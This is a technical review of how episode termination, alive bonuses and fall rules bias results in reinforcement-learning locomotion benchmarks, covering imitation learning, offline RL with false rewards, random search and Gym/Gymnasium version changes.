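For *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks, with dozens of settings chosen at random, and compared the 95th percentile of the scores for each option. In five of the tasks (Hopper, Walker2d, Ant, Humanoid and one in which a robot hand must not drop a pen), episodes varied in length and longer ones were usually better. On these tasks, the reward −log(1−D) did much better than the others, but the advantage disappeared once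 the absorbing state had its own learned reward. They conclude that much of the learning had come from reward bias rather than imitation of the expert.

This is the strongest evidence in the group, because it doesn't depend on one algorithm or one set of tuned parameters. It also casts doubt on older comparisons in which a new imitation method did well on Hopper or Walker2d with an always-positive reward and no correction for episode endings.

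### Two tests with three states

A researcher can check an implementation for this bias in minutes with the two three-state tasks in *DERAIL*. One task favours continuing and the other favours stopping, so an algorithm with a built-in bias towards either will pass one and fail the other.

The tests compared three public implementations of generative adversarial imitation learning, with 15 seeds each. Two matched the expert when continuing was right and did worse than random when stopping was right. The third did the reverse. Readers therefore can't tell which way a paper's agents were biased unless the paper gives the reward formula or the code as well as the method's name.

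On both tasks, an implementation of Christiano and colleagues' preference method reached expert scores in some runs and random scores in others. It compared segments of equal length and ignored whether they led to early termination. Since every step in a task gave the same reward, all segments looked equally good, and the learned reward stayed at its random starting values. The network's initialization therefore determined whether the agent continued or stopped, a clear case of the missing constant from Knox and colleagues' analysis.

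### A learned reward for the absorbing state

Kostrikov and colleagues' own remedy is to stop assuming that the absorbing state pays zero. They add a marker to each observation that shows whether the agent is in the absorbing state, and the discriminator scores that state like any other. If the agent earns r per step by continuing and r_a per step in the absorbing state, ending the episode costs it

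γ(r − r_a)/(1 − γ)

or 99(r − r_a) at γ = 0.99. A constant added to both rewards cancels out, so the sign of the formula no longer decides whether to stop. If the expert hoppers never fall, the discriminator learns that the absorbing state is unlike the expert, and r_a is low. If every demonstration ends at a goal, r_a is high.

They tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block or push one block next to another, using 600 demonstrations that people gave in virtual reality. The always-positive reward failed completely without the correction, while their full method learned quickly. These results and those of Orsini and colleagues make the learned absorbing-state reward the best-supported remedy for locomotion.

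Its main weakness is that all endings share one absorbing state. Jena and colleagues point out that an agent may therefore be unable to tell success from failure. At γ = 0.99, the absorbing state counts for as much as 99 ordinary steps, so an agent that opens the wrong door loses a little reward on the last step but still collects the large reward for ending the episode. In GoToDoor, the method succeeded only 26% of the time, though they tested their own version with a different learning algorithm from the original, so some of the shortfall may have other causes. The weakness matters less in Hopper or Humanoid, where nearly every ending other than the time limit is a fall.

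The remedy also requires access to the environment's code or a wrapper around it, and the discriminator must learn a reward for the absorbing state. Computing the value of that state directly from the formula would be simpler, but Kostrikov and colleagues found it much less stable in practice. If a program recorded time limits as terminations, an expert hopper that had never fallen would appear to finish in the absorbing state, and the discriminator would treat falling as expert behaviour.

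Later methods also account for the value of absorbing states. *LS-IQ* (2023) learns the values of actions from demonstrations without a separate discriminator. It corrects IQ-Learn, an earlier method that set the value of absorbing states to zero and whose agent did not consistently reach its goal. *RAPID* (2025) uses LS-IQ, including its treatment of absorbing states, to train a planner for fast drone flight.

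### Rewards that can take either sign

Jena and colleagues recommend the reward log D − log(1−D), which is positive for expert-like steps and negative for the rest. In their hypothetical example with a perfect discriminator, a wrong action gets a reward of −R, so looping next to the goal has a negative return and finishing is better. Using this reward requires no change to the environment, and it had the best success rates in their table.

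Wang's results for the same formula on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant were close to zero. The problem probably arises at the start of training, which the argument about a perfect discriminator leaves out. An untrained walker moves nothing like the expert, so the discriminator can easily tell them apart and D is low. At D = 0.1, the walker receives a reward of −2.2 per step, so it gains by falling and ending the episode. Kostrikov and colleagues had described this failure two years before Jena and colleagues proposed the remedy. It does less damage in the gridworlds, because an agent trained to end the episode quickly will sometimes do so by reaching the goal, whereas a walker that falls quickly gets no practice at walking.

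The learning algorithm matters too. On BipedalWalker, another walking task, Wang found that the formula worked very well with TD3 and poorly with PPO. When Orsini and colleagues combined the formula with a learned absorbing-state reward, it became the best choice on every task with demonstrations from trained agents. So the formula seems good, but it doesn't replace a correction for episode endings.

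Some researchers instead choose the sign of the reward to suit the task. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) studies robot manipulation, where success ends the episode. To keep the agent from stalling, it subtracts the largest possible reward from the reward at every step, which makes all rewards negative. That is reasonable if only success ends the episode, but a walker with the same reward would fall on purpose to end the episode sooner.

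### Episodes of fixed length

Running every episode to the time limit, with no fall rule, removes the termination bias whatever the sign of the reward, as in HalfCheetah. The constant that preference learning leaves undetermined also stops mattering, because it adds the same total to every episode. Here, an alive bonus given only while the body is in range has the same effect as an equal penalty for each step out of range. A learner has to discover this preference for staying in range from people or demonstrations, so fixed-length episodes are the fairest test of whether it can.

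Removing early termination can hurt training, as Peng and colleagues' acrobatic characters showed. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) found a similar effect in instruction-following tasks. When an episode ended as soon as the agent declared itself done, success rates on three tasks were above 99%. When the episode continued after that point, they fell to 64%, 47% and 16%. The paper attributes the higher success rates to richer data, since ending episodes early fits more of them into the same number of steps. The change may also have altered the incentives, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

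Demonstrations may not fit a fixed episode length either. In two of the tasks that Orsini and colleagues used, opening a door and hammering a nail, human demonstrators stopped when they considered the job finished. The agent's episodes always lasted 200 steps, so the agent could not match the demonstrators exactly.

Recent work therefore still uses early termination on purpose. *MIMIC-MJX* (2025), which trains simulated animals to reproduce recorded movements, ends an episode when the body strays too far from the recording, to avoid collecting data in states the animal can't recover from. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) uses the leaked information as the training signal. Its agents learn to reach goals without a written reward by estimating which states they are likely to visit in the future. Ordinary versions of this method overestimate the agents' chances because they ignore the future that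 a failure cuts off. The paper corrects the estimate using only whether each episode ended in failure, which improved both survival and goal-reaching in navigation and locomotion tasks. It counts an episode that reaches the time limit as survived, even if the agent was about to fall.

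## Offline training on data cut short by falls

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner must find a policy from a fixed set of recorded steps, without access to the simulator. Each step consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. If the fall rule was on during recording, it can still affect training through what the data include and omit.

The standard datasets come from *D4RL* (2020), a benchmark suite whose locomotion part covers Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) calls this part the most widely used benchmark in the field. Each body has several datasets, named after the policies that produced them. According to *Efficient and Uncertainty-Aware Diffusion Framework for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a "medium" policy reaches about 30% of expert performance.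 "Medium-replay" contains steps from that policy's training, including early steps when it performed poorly, and "medium-expert" mixes steps from the medium and expert policies. Scores run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert.

An offline learner can't test its guesses. If it overrates an action that isn't in the data, no bad result will ever correct the estimate. Many offline algorithms are therefore pessimistic about whatever the data don't cover. In a simple version that *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the value estimate for an action a in state s is

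estimated reward + estimated value of what follows − Γ(s, a)

where Γ(s, a) is a penalty that is larger when the data contain fewer examples of that action in that state. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes pessimism as encouraging the learner to stay within the data, whereas the optimism common in online learning encourages it to leave them.

### Hopping without a true reward

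Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well offline algorithms do when the rewards in the data are wrong. They set every reward to zero, drew each one at random between 0 and 1, or reversed the sign of the true reward. They trained five algorithms on 15 locomotion datasets, with ten random seeds per setting, and scored each final policy on the true reward over 50 episodes. Of the five, ATAC and PSPI are provably pessimistic, IQL and CQL are popular in practice, and Decision Transformer predicts actions from recent steps and a requested return.

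The table gives ATAC's average scores on eight of the datasets. "Cloning" is behavioural cloning, which ignores rewards.

| Dataset | Average recorded episode (steps) | Recorded policy | Cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-random | 22 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| hopper-medium | 457 | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 197 | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
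| walker2d-medium | 840 | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 276 | 14.8 | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 1,000 | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 1,000 | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| halfcheetah-expert | 1,000 | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On hopper-medium, all three false rewards led to higher scores than the true one. Hoppers trained with zero reward stayed up for almost exactly 1,000 steps on average, more than twice as long as the recorded hoppers. Under the negated reward, a hopper moving at 1 m/s loses about 2 points per step, so an online learner would do best to fall at once, yet the hoppers ATAC trained on that reward stayed up for 998 steps.

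The random rewards average 0.5 per step, so they work somewhat like an alive bonus. The zero and negated rewards are therefore stricter tests.

### From short episodes to steady hopping

Suppose a recorded hopper tips too far forward at step 300 and the fall rule ends the episode. The data include the off-balance posture but little or nothing about what could follow it, while they include many continuations of a steady mid-hop posture. A pessimistic learner gives the off-balance posture a low value, and bootstrapping passes that value back to the actions that led there. In similar postures, the learner then prefers actions from episodes that lasted longer.

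Behavioural cloning copies all the actions in the data, including those that led to falls. A pessimistic learner can avoid those actions and combine good stretches from different episodes, which is probably why it stays upright longer than the policy that produced the data.

This explains why the learner stays upright. Its high scores also depend on length bias: longer episodes in the data have higher returns because the fall rule ended the bad episodes early. In hopper-medium, an episode's return is almost proportional to its length. The medium policy hops forward for as long as it stays up, so a learner that stays within that policy's data also hops forward.

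The loss that the learner expects for leaving the data works like a fall penalty, so even with zero rewards it should stay within the data for as long as possible. Li and colleagues' settings for ATAC let its training targets go as low as −200 when all rewards are zero. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of that size is equivalent to an alive bonus of 2 per step, twice Hopper's actual bonus. (How close the estimates come to this limit depends on how pessimistic the algorithm is.)

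With the negated reward, the lower limit is twice the value of receiving the worst recorded reward forever. Hopping at 2 m/s earns a reward of about −3 per step, for a discounted total of −300, so the limit is −600 or lower. Leaving the data can therefore still be valued lower than continuing to hop, which would explain why the hoppers don't learn to fall.

### Removing the end flags

Li and colleagues removed the terminal transitions, the steps on which the hopper or walker falls, from the data for all the false-reward runs, so nothing in the remaining data marked an ending as a fall. The offline learners therefore couldn't pick up the task from the zero value that follows a termination, as online learners can, and instead got the information from which states the data covered.

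They had a reason for removing these steps. With an end flag, falling is a recorded behaviour that leads to an absorbing state, so a learner could stay within the data by falling. But this means that the false-reward runs differ from the ordinary ones in two ways. To separate them, Li and colleagues also trained four of the algorithms on the true reward with the terminal transitions removed. These are the scores on walker2d-medium:

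| Algorithm | True reward | True reward, falls removed | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 86.8 | 86.4 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| PSPI | 87.7 | 85.2 | 71.2 | 72.2 | 77.5 |
| IQL | 78.4 | 39.3 | 62.8 | 72.0 | 53.3 |
| CQL | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |
| Decision Transformer | 76.6 | not tested | 75.7 | 75.8 | 75.5 |

Once the terminal transitions are removed, CQL does as badly with the true reward as with wrong ones. Li and colleagues suspect that its training becomes unstable without end flags. Its failures with wrong rewards here are therefore not good evidence that it needs correct ones.

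The same control weakens one of ATAC's more surprising results. On hopper-random, ATAC scored 5.6 with the true reward and 22.6 with zero rewards, but removing the terminal transitions raised the true-reward score to 18.8. On hopper-medium, removing them raised the true-reward score only from 84.8 to 88.1, so the zero-reward score of 94.0 is still surprising.

Decision Transformer's near-identical scores probably have a different cause, since it doesn't explicitly maximize returns. Li and colleagues set its target return to one from the top 10% of the data. Under the negated reward, the shortest episodes in hopper-medium should have the highest returns. But its hoppers stayed up for 633 steps, compared with 630 under the true reward, so the target return apparently made little difference.

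The true reward also had some influence on the false-reward runs. For every algorithm except Decision Transformer, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings per dataset and reward, and chose the one with the best true score over two seeds. They then reported results on ten new seeds, so the scores aren't just due to lucky seeds, but someone without access to the true reward couldn't have chosen the settings this way.

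### HalfCheetah and the mixed datasets

HalfCheetah episodes don't end when the robot falls, so its datasets have no length bias. On halfcheetah-medium, ATAC with false rewards scored about the same as behavioural cloning. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, its score dropped from 91.5 with the true reward to between 41 and 46 with false ones. Both the medium and the expert runs in that dataset last 1,000 steps, so staying within the data doesn't favour the faster expert runs. ATAC with false rewards still scored well on halfcheetah-expert because any policy that stays close to expert data will run well.

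The medium-replay datasets for Hopper and Walker2d provide a less clear contrast. Li and colleagues emphasize that false rewards did worse than the true one there, because the mixed data contain several ways to stay upright. But ATAC with zero rewards still scored 39 points higher than cloning on Hopper and 48 higher on Walker2d, compared with 41 higher on hopper-medium. Length bias seems to have helped about as much as before, but the true reward could add much more.

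Length bias favors long episodes but doesn't determine what the agent does during them, as PSPI's result on hopper-medium-replay shows. With the negated reward, its hoppers stayed up for all 1,000 steps in every run but scored only 31. A hopper earns roughly that from the alive bonus alone, so they were almost certainly standing still. The negated reward penalizes speed, and the mixed data evidently included enough standing for PSPI to learn it.

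Neither contrast isolates the effect of the fall rule. A cleaner test would record the same hopper policy with the fall rule on and off, then train on each dataset separately. Li and colleagues don't include this comparison in their experiments.

### What the theorem guarantees

Li and colleagues' proof has two parts. The first shows that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximizes the recorded reward among policies that stay within the recorded states and actions. Such an algorithm does nearly as well as possible under every reward function that matches the data, including one with a huge penalty outside the data. Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct.

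The second part adds the assumption that the data are positively biased, which they are to the degree that policies satisfying the constraint also do well on the true reward. Training with a false reward then selects only among good policies. The learned policy's return falls short of the best possible by at most ε, a measure of how bad the worst of these policies can be, plus terms that shrink with more data and more pessimism.

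Length bias is one way to meet the assumption. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and every recorded step earns within 0.1 of the maximum. At γ = 0.99, a policy that never leaves the data loses at most 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 of a possible return of 100. The guarantee is much weaker if the data include standing still. A hopper earns about 3 per step at 2 m/s and 1 when standing, so a policy that stays within the data might get only a third of the return.

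The theorem also assumes that the data cover what the best policy would do, and it doesn't account for the difficulty of finding a policy that stays within the data. The proofs apply to nine algorithms, including ATAC and PSPI but not IQL, CQL or Decision Transformer.

If the data contain only safe states, the theorem implies that a pessimistic learner will mostly stay safe. Li and colleagues tested this on 16 navigation tasks by deleting every step that broke a safety rule. ATAC stayed within the safety limit on nine tasks, while the best specialized algorithm for each task did so on seven. But ATAC exceeded the limit by a factor of about three to six on the four tasks that involve circling.

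The bias can also arise when episodes end on success. In 15 robot-arm tasks, Li and colleagues ended episodes when the arm reached its goal and let failures run to the 500-step limit. The successful episodes were shorter, but their end flag made the goal an absorbing state, so reaching it counted as staying within the data. ATAC and PSPI, trained with false rewards, generally matched or beat behavior cloning. Without the end flag, all episodes would have had the same length and the bias would generally have been absent.

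### Testing offline algorithms with false rewards

Li and colleagues propose training every offline algorithm on false rewards as well as the true one, to find out how much of its score comes from maximizing the reward. They combine the results into an estimate of the data's bias:

estimated bias = J\*/(J\* − J_worst)

J\* is the estimated best possible return, and J_worst is the lowest of the three returns obtained with false rewards. The estimate calculated from these two values is infinite if J_worst reaches J\*. *Survival Instinct in Offline RL*, the paper's companion web page, encourages researchers to compute this estimate for new algorithms and benchmarks.

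With 100 as the best score, the number computed from ATAC's results is about 12 for hopper-medium, 3.7 for walker2d-medium and 1.9 for hopper-medium-replay. CQL's results on hopper-medium give only 1.6, so the number depends on the algorithm as well as the dataset. It also doesn't distinguish length bias from imitation, since halfcheetah-expert gets about 13 although all its episodes are equally long. Comparing false-reward scores with behavioural cloning helps tell the two apart. ATAC's false-reward scores beat cloning by about 40 points on hopper-medium, but not by even one point on halfcheetah-expert.

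The test affects how to interpret published totals. *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (2026) compares algorithms on nine D4RL datasets: medium, medium-replay and medium-expert for each of the three bodies. On these nine, Li and colleagues' scores add up to 759 for ATAC with the true reward, 630 for ATAC with zero rewards, and 470 for cloning. ATAC therefore gets 83% of its total without any reward information in the data.

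Shin, Dragan and Brown had independently made a similar observation in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) and *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023). They replaced the rewards with zero or with the dataset's average reward and trained policies with the AWR algorithm, using three seeds. On hopper-medium, the returns were 1,152 with the true reward, 1,193 with the average and 964 with zero. HalfCheetah's medium and medium-replay datasets also lost little, which length bias can't explain. AWR with zero rewards reduces to behavioural cloning, so imitation is the better explanation here.

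A constant reward equal to the average did better than a reward of zero on all five Hopper datasets, but on only three of the five HalfCheetah datasets. This pattern would be expected if the constant acted as an alive bonus in Hopper, though three seeds are too few to be sure.

The finding complicates research on learned rewards, which often uses these datasets. For example, *SR-Reward* (2025) and *From Novelty to Imitation* (2025) both evaluate learned rewards on D4RL data. A high score in such a study is evidence for the learned reward only if the same algorithm scores lower when every reward is set to zero.

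Some researchers have changed their benchmarks. Shin and colleagues kept only datasets on which uninformative rewards reduced performance by about 20% or more, and HalfCheetah-random was the only locomotion dataset that qualified. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) introduces new datasets because policies trained with wrong rewards can score well on D4RL. Existing methods failed on many of the new tasks even with a large number of human comparisons. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports two reference scores for every offline task, one from training with the true reward and one from training with every reward set to zero. On most tasks, policies trained with learned rewards score between the two.

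The fall rule is still easy to overlook. *MOORL* (2025) describes D4RL's locomotion episodes as typically lasting 1,000 steps without early termination. That is true of HalfCheetah, but episodes in hopper-medium-replay average 197 steps.

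## How benchmark design skewed published comparisons

Researchers usually compare algorithms under a benchmark's default rules, but a rule that helps one kind of algorithm can hinder another. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) encountered this problem in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, when they tested a very simple method on Gym's MuJoCo tasks.

### A search that learned to stand still

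Their method has no neural network and no value estimate. The policy is a matrix M that turns the observed state into torques by multiplication, with no randomness in the actions. To improve it, the program picks a random direction δ, runs an episode with M + νδ and another with M − νδ (ν is a small number), and changes M in proportion to

(return of M + νδ − return of M − νδ) × δ

It averages this over many directions. One version uses only the directions that produced the highest returns.

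With the default rewards, the search found policies that stood still for 1,000 steps. Mania and colleagues thought these were probably local optima. They subtracted the alive bonus from the reward during training, but still scored the finished policies on the default reward, averaged over 100 episodes.

Two trial episodes show why the bonus matters so much to this method. If one humanoid stands for all 1,000 steps and another moves forward at 1 m/s but falls after 100, their returns are 5,000 and 625, ignoring the small costs, so the search shifts strongly towards standing. Without the bonus, the returns are 0 and 125, and the search shifts towards moving forward. The remaining training reward measures almost only distance, at about 83 points per metre in Humanoid.

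With the alive bonus subtracted, the search found policies that moved. Its best Humanoid policy averaged 11,600 on the default reward. The bonus can account for at most 5,000 of that, so the humanoid must have averaged at least 5.3 m/s. Some random seeds produced odd gaits, such as hopping on one leg or walking backwards, but the humanoid still travelled.

The paper's main results include no runs with the bonus left in, so they don't show how often the search got stuck or on which bodies. That it got stuck is easy to believe, because the arithmetic predicts it and later researchers ran into the same problem.

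### Why a bonus could still help TD3

Mania and colleagues suggested that the designers had probably added the bonus to help policies with random actions. Such policies keep the body moving, so they are less likely than deterministic ones to settle into a motionless pose.

In *Learning to Locomote*, by contrast, TD3 learned to walk with a bonus of 1 and failed without one. TD3's policy is also deterministic, but TD3 adds noise to its actions while collecting data, so this result fits the explanation if randomness during training is what matters.

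Randomness can't be the whole explanation, because TD3 agents stood still when the bonus was 5, despite the noise. Pardo and colleagues' hoppers also stood still at γ = 1, although they trained with PPO, which samples actions at random.

Discounting probably matters too. The random search compares undiscounted returns, which favour standing more than TD3's discounted returns do. A humanoid walking at 1 m/s needs 800 steps to match standing without discounting, but only 161 with it. TD3 can also use its value estimates to evaluate individual actions, while the search gets one return per episode and can't credit a promising first step separately from the fall that followed. None of these studies varied the discount factor, the noise and the bonus together, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

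### Later searches without the bonus

Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Multitask Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning with Long and Short Episodes*, saw the same behaviour in Humanoid and copied the remedy, subtracting 5 from the reward at every training step. Their policies were neural networks with two hidden layers, so the problem isn't limited to linear policies. They compared three evolutionary methods, which also try changes to a policy's parameters and keep those that score well. If all three trained on the changed reward, as the description suggests, the subtraction gave none of them an advantage over the others.

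*EvoTorch* (2023), a library for evolutionary search, delays the bonus instead of removing it. In its Humanoid example, the agent gets no bonus for the first 400 steps. The bonus then rises steadily to 10 by step 700 and stays there. This is meant to make the bonus matter only once the agents have learned to walk and their episodes are longer.

This works as long as no early policy can stand for much more than 400 steps. A humanoid that stands for the full 1,000 steps collects about 4,500, nearly as much as under the constant bonus. A humanoid running at 2 m/s would need to stay up for 800 steps to earn as much as one that stands, compared with 667 under the default rules. The delay makes it harder for the search to drift towards standing, but once the search has found standing, 
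it is slightly more difficult to beat.

The constant alive bonus is still used outside evolutionary search. *HuMBLE* (2026) trains humanoids with reinforcement learning and gives them a constant survival reward at each step to discourage early termination and keep the total reward positive.

### Training on one reward and scoring on another

Mania and colleagues took the scores of competing methods from earlier papers, whose agents had presumably trained with the bonus in place. The random search was therefore probably the only method trained on a reward adjusted to suit it. HalfCheetah provides a partial check because it has no bonus to subtract. The table compares the search with soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns a policy with random actions, and with TRPO, from *Trust Region Policy Optimization*. The SAC and TRPO scores are approximate because Mania and colleagues read them off published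 plots.

| Task | Alive bonus | Training steps | Random search | SAC | TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1 | 2 million | 3,306 | 3,000 | 1,250 |
| Walker2d | 1 | 5 million | 4,205 | 3,500 | 800 |
| Ant | 1 | 10 million | 2,072 | 2,500 | 0 |
| HalfCheetah | none | 10 million | 5,024 | 11,500 | 1,800 |

The search roughly matched SAC on the three tasks with a bonus but scored less than half as much on HalfCheetah, which has none. This would be expected if subtracting the bonus helped the search or if the bonus hurt SAC. But HalfCheetah could suit SAC for unrelated reasons, and the search also beat TRPO there. A fair test would train every method with and without the bonus and report the better result for each. The TD3 experiment suggests that some methods would do worse without the bonus.

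Standing still earns about 1,000 in Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, and several scores in these comparisons are no higher. TRPO scored roughly 0 in Ant. After one million steps of Walker2d, the random search averaged 894 and three earlier methods between about 800 and 1,000. Only PPO, with about 3,500, clearly beat standing still. Scores near 1,000 could come from walkers that stand, shuffle or run briefly and fall, so they are a poor basis for comparing how well the other four methods learned to walk.

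### Humanoid scores that need no walking

The problem is largest in Humanoid, because its bonus is 5. Papers often report how many episodes an algorithm needs to reach a certain score. Gu and colleagues used a threshold of 2,500, and Rajeswaran and colleagues used 5,280. Mania and colleagues considered neither threshold meaningful for locomotion and used 6,000, as Salimans and colleagues had.

With Gymnasium's current weights and no costs, these thresholds require the following:

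| Threshold | What is enough to reach it |
|---|---|
| 2,500 | Standing still for 500 steps (7.5 seconds) |
| 5,280 | Staying up for 1,000 steps and moving 3.4 m, an average of 0.22 m/s |
| 6,000 | Staying up for 1,000 steps and moving 12 m, an average of 0.8 m/s |

Standing still earns about 5,000 of the 5,280 points, or roughly 95%. The rest need not all come from walking, since a humanoid that stands still and then falls forward by a metre at the end gains about 83 points from the fall.

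Mania and colleagues estimated from Rajeswaran and colleagues' learning curves that the humanoid policies reached a reward of 6,000 after about 130,000 episodes, so those humanoids must have moved. The threshold of 5,280 could still distort the comparison of learning speeds, because the time taken to reach it mostly reflects how soon an algorithm learns to balance.

Averages and percentages can mislead in the same way. Suppose the best known policy runs at 2 m/s for a full episode and scores 7,500:

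| Behaviour | Score | Share of best score | Distance | Share of best distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing for 1,000 steps | 5,000 | 67% | 0 m | 0% |
| Running at 2 m/s, falling after 500 steps | 3,750 | 50% | 15 m | 50% |
| Walking at 1 m/s for 1,000 steps | 6,250 | 83% | 15 m | 50% |
| Running at 2 m/s for 1,000 steps | 7,500 | 100% | 30 m | 100% |

A motionless humanoid seems to have solved two thirds of the task, and it scores higher than a runner that falls after 15 m. An algorithm averages 6,250 if half its seeds learn to stand still and half learn to run at 2 m/s, which is the same score as an algorithm that reliably learns to walk at 1 m/s.

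Subtracting 5,000 from every score would be wrong for agents that fall, because they never collected the full alive bonus. Reporting distance travelled and episode length separately would avoid this problem and let readers who care about stability weigh the two themselves.

The effect is smaller in the other tasks. Mania and colleagues used thresholds of 3,120 for Hopper, 4,390 for Walker2d and 3,580 for Ant, and an agent that stands still reaches only 23% to 32% of these scores.

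### Same name, different rules

Scores from different papers are also comparable only if the papers used the same task, and tasks with the same name can differ. Mania and colleagues left Humanoid and Swimmer out of their comparison with SAC because the SAC paper had used the versions from rllab, the software behind Duan and colleagues' suite. Haarnoja and colleagues, who developed SAC, told them that Gym's Humanoid was harder for SAC because it represents the body's state differently, and that Gym's Swimmer was harder because of its reward. Humanoid's alive bonus also differed, so standing for 1,000 steps earns 200 at Duan and colleagues' 0.2 per step, compared with 5,000 in Gym.

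Reimplementations add more versions of a benchmark. In a GitHub discussion titled *Inconsistency in solved return for Humanoid environment*, a user of the Brax simulator asked what score counts as solving Humanoid. A project member pointed to a figure in which agents reached 6,000 to 8,000, but warned that Brax had changed considerably since then. The user's own agents did not look successful until they scored about 12,100 to 12,400.

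Even within Gym and Gymnasium, the tasks have changed several times. The Farama Foundation's version histories and release notes list these changes, among others:

| Version | Change |
|---|---|
| v1 | Time limit for robot tasks raised to 1,000 steps |
| v2 and v3 | Contact forces reportedly always zero with some newer versions of the software that connects Python to MuJoCo |
| v2 and v3, from Gym 0.21 | Slightly different humanoid body |
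| v4 | Humanoid's contact cost always zero because of a bug; Ant's contact forces off by default |
| v4, from Gymnasium 0.29 (July 2023) | Updated Hopper and Walker2d models |
| v5 | Contact costs restored, alive bonus corrected, equal friction on both of Walker2d's feet |

Some of these changes came without a new version number. The Farama Foundation warns that Humanoid results from before and after Gym 0.21 aren't comparable, yet a paper from either period could correctly call its task "Humanoid-v3". Gymnasium 0.29 also changed the Hopper and Walker2d models, seven months before the Farama Foundation released the first test version of the v5 tasks.

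The missing contact forces probably affected the agent's observations more than its reward. In Ant, the environment limits each force component to between −1 and 1, then squares it and multiplies it by 0.0005. With about 80 components, the penalty can't exceed roughly 0.04 per step, or 40 points per episode. But according to the Farama Foundation's reference page, 78 of the 105 observation values in version 5 are contact forces. An agent on an affected installation of version 3 would have received zeros for these forces. Users who discussed the fault on GitHub advised using the same software versions as the paper one wants to compare with.

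A flawed comparison may have influenced the benchmark's design. Lightrun's *MuJoCo.Ant contact forces being off by default*, a repost of a bug report, describes how the developers turned off Ant's contact forces in version 4 after comparing agents with and without them. The two groups had different reward functions, so the experiment couldn't isolate the effect of including contact forces in the observations. If the reward functions differed only in the contact cost, the resulting reward gap was at most about 40 points per episode, and the decision may have been right anyway.

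Version 5 makes it even more important to state the settings, because users can now load other robots into the same tasks. In the Farama Foundation's examples, one four-legged robot runs in "Ant-v5" with a control-cost weight of 0.001 and another with 0.05. The small humanoid OP3 runs in "Humanoid-v5" with no control or contact cost, a permitted height of 0.275 to 0.5 m and the default bonus of 5. If it walks at 0.3 m/s, the bonus makes up 93% of its reward.

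EnvPool's *Mujoco (gym)* describes a fast reimplementation of versions 4 and 5 that still accepts many v2 and v3 names as aliases. If a paper gives only the task name, readers may therefore not know which code ran. In offline research, by contrast, papers from 2026 still report results on D4RL, whose 2020 recordings predate the corrections made in version 5.

### How much the bonus bug paid

Before version 5, the alive bonus didn't quite follow its own description. The older Gymnasium documentation described it as a reward for being healthy after a step, but the code for Hopper calculated

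bonus × (healthy or fall rule on)

where the bracket counts as 1 if either condition is true and 0 otherwise. The blog post *2020 01 12 Mujoco* (2020) reproduces most of this code from version 3, and MushroomRL's *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.mujoco_envs.hopper* contains the same formula in a separate reimplementation.

The fall rule was on by default, so the bracketed condition was true on every step, including the step of the fall. Because the episode ended there, the bug added exactly one extra bonus per fall, which was 1 in Hopper and 5 in Humanoid. If a user turned off the fall rule, the condition was true only while the body was healthy, and the formula worked as described.

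The extra bonus is too small to matter for published scores of trained agents, but it makes more difference for untrained ones. An untrained hopper that falls on step 22 would have collected 22 points in bonuses instead of 21, about 5% more.

The bug could have done more damage if a researcher disabled the fall rule by ignoring the end signal. The older Walker2d code in the same blog post adds 1 to the reward unconditionally on every step, so the walker would have kept collecting the bonus while lying on the ground. With every episode equally long, this wouldn't have changed the best policy, but it would have made a fallen walker's score look like that of a standing one.

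The Farama Foundation reports that correcting the bonus led to faster learning. This seems surprising, since the change alters Humanoid's hidden fall penalty by only 1%. Learning is possibly faster because the reward now drops by 5 on the step of the fall itself. This gives the algorithm an immediate signal it previously lacked early in training, before the value estimates reflect the reward lost by falling.

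### Learned models that already know the fall rule

Model-based algorithms learn to predict how the body moves and then plan or train on imagined steps, so they also need to know when an imagined episode should end. If the model has no fall rule, an imagined hopper can fall over and keep collecting predicted rewards. If the model has to learn the rule, small errors can have large effects. A predicted torso height of 0.69 m instead of 0.71 m ends a hopper's imagined episode and removes the value of all later steps, just as treating a time limit as a termination does.

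In *Benchmarking Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Wang, Bao and colleagues compared a range of model-based algorithms and found that early termination generally lowered their performance. But they also considered it almost necessary for learning efficiently with a body as complex as Humanoid. They named this "early-termination dilemma" as one of three main research challenges for the field.

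Short planning horizons may be part of the reason. Suppose a planner looks 30 steps ahead, with no value estimate for what comes later, and considers a plan in which the hopper falls on step 25. The planner counts only about 5 points in lost bonuses, although the full discounted loss is close to 100. A lunge that gains 5 cm earns 6.25 points, so the planner could choose it over steady hopping. The end of the plan has the same effect here as the time limit has in the last-moment lunge.

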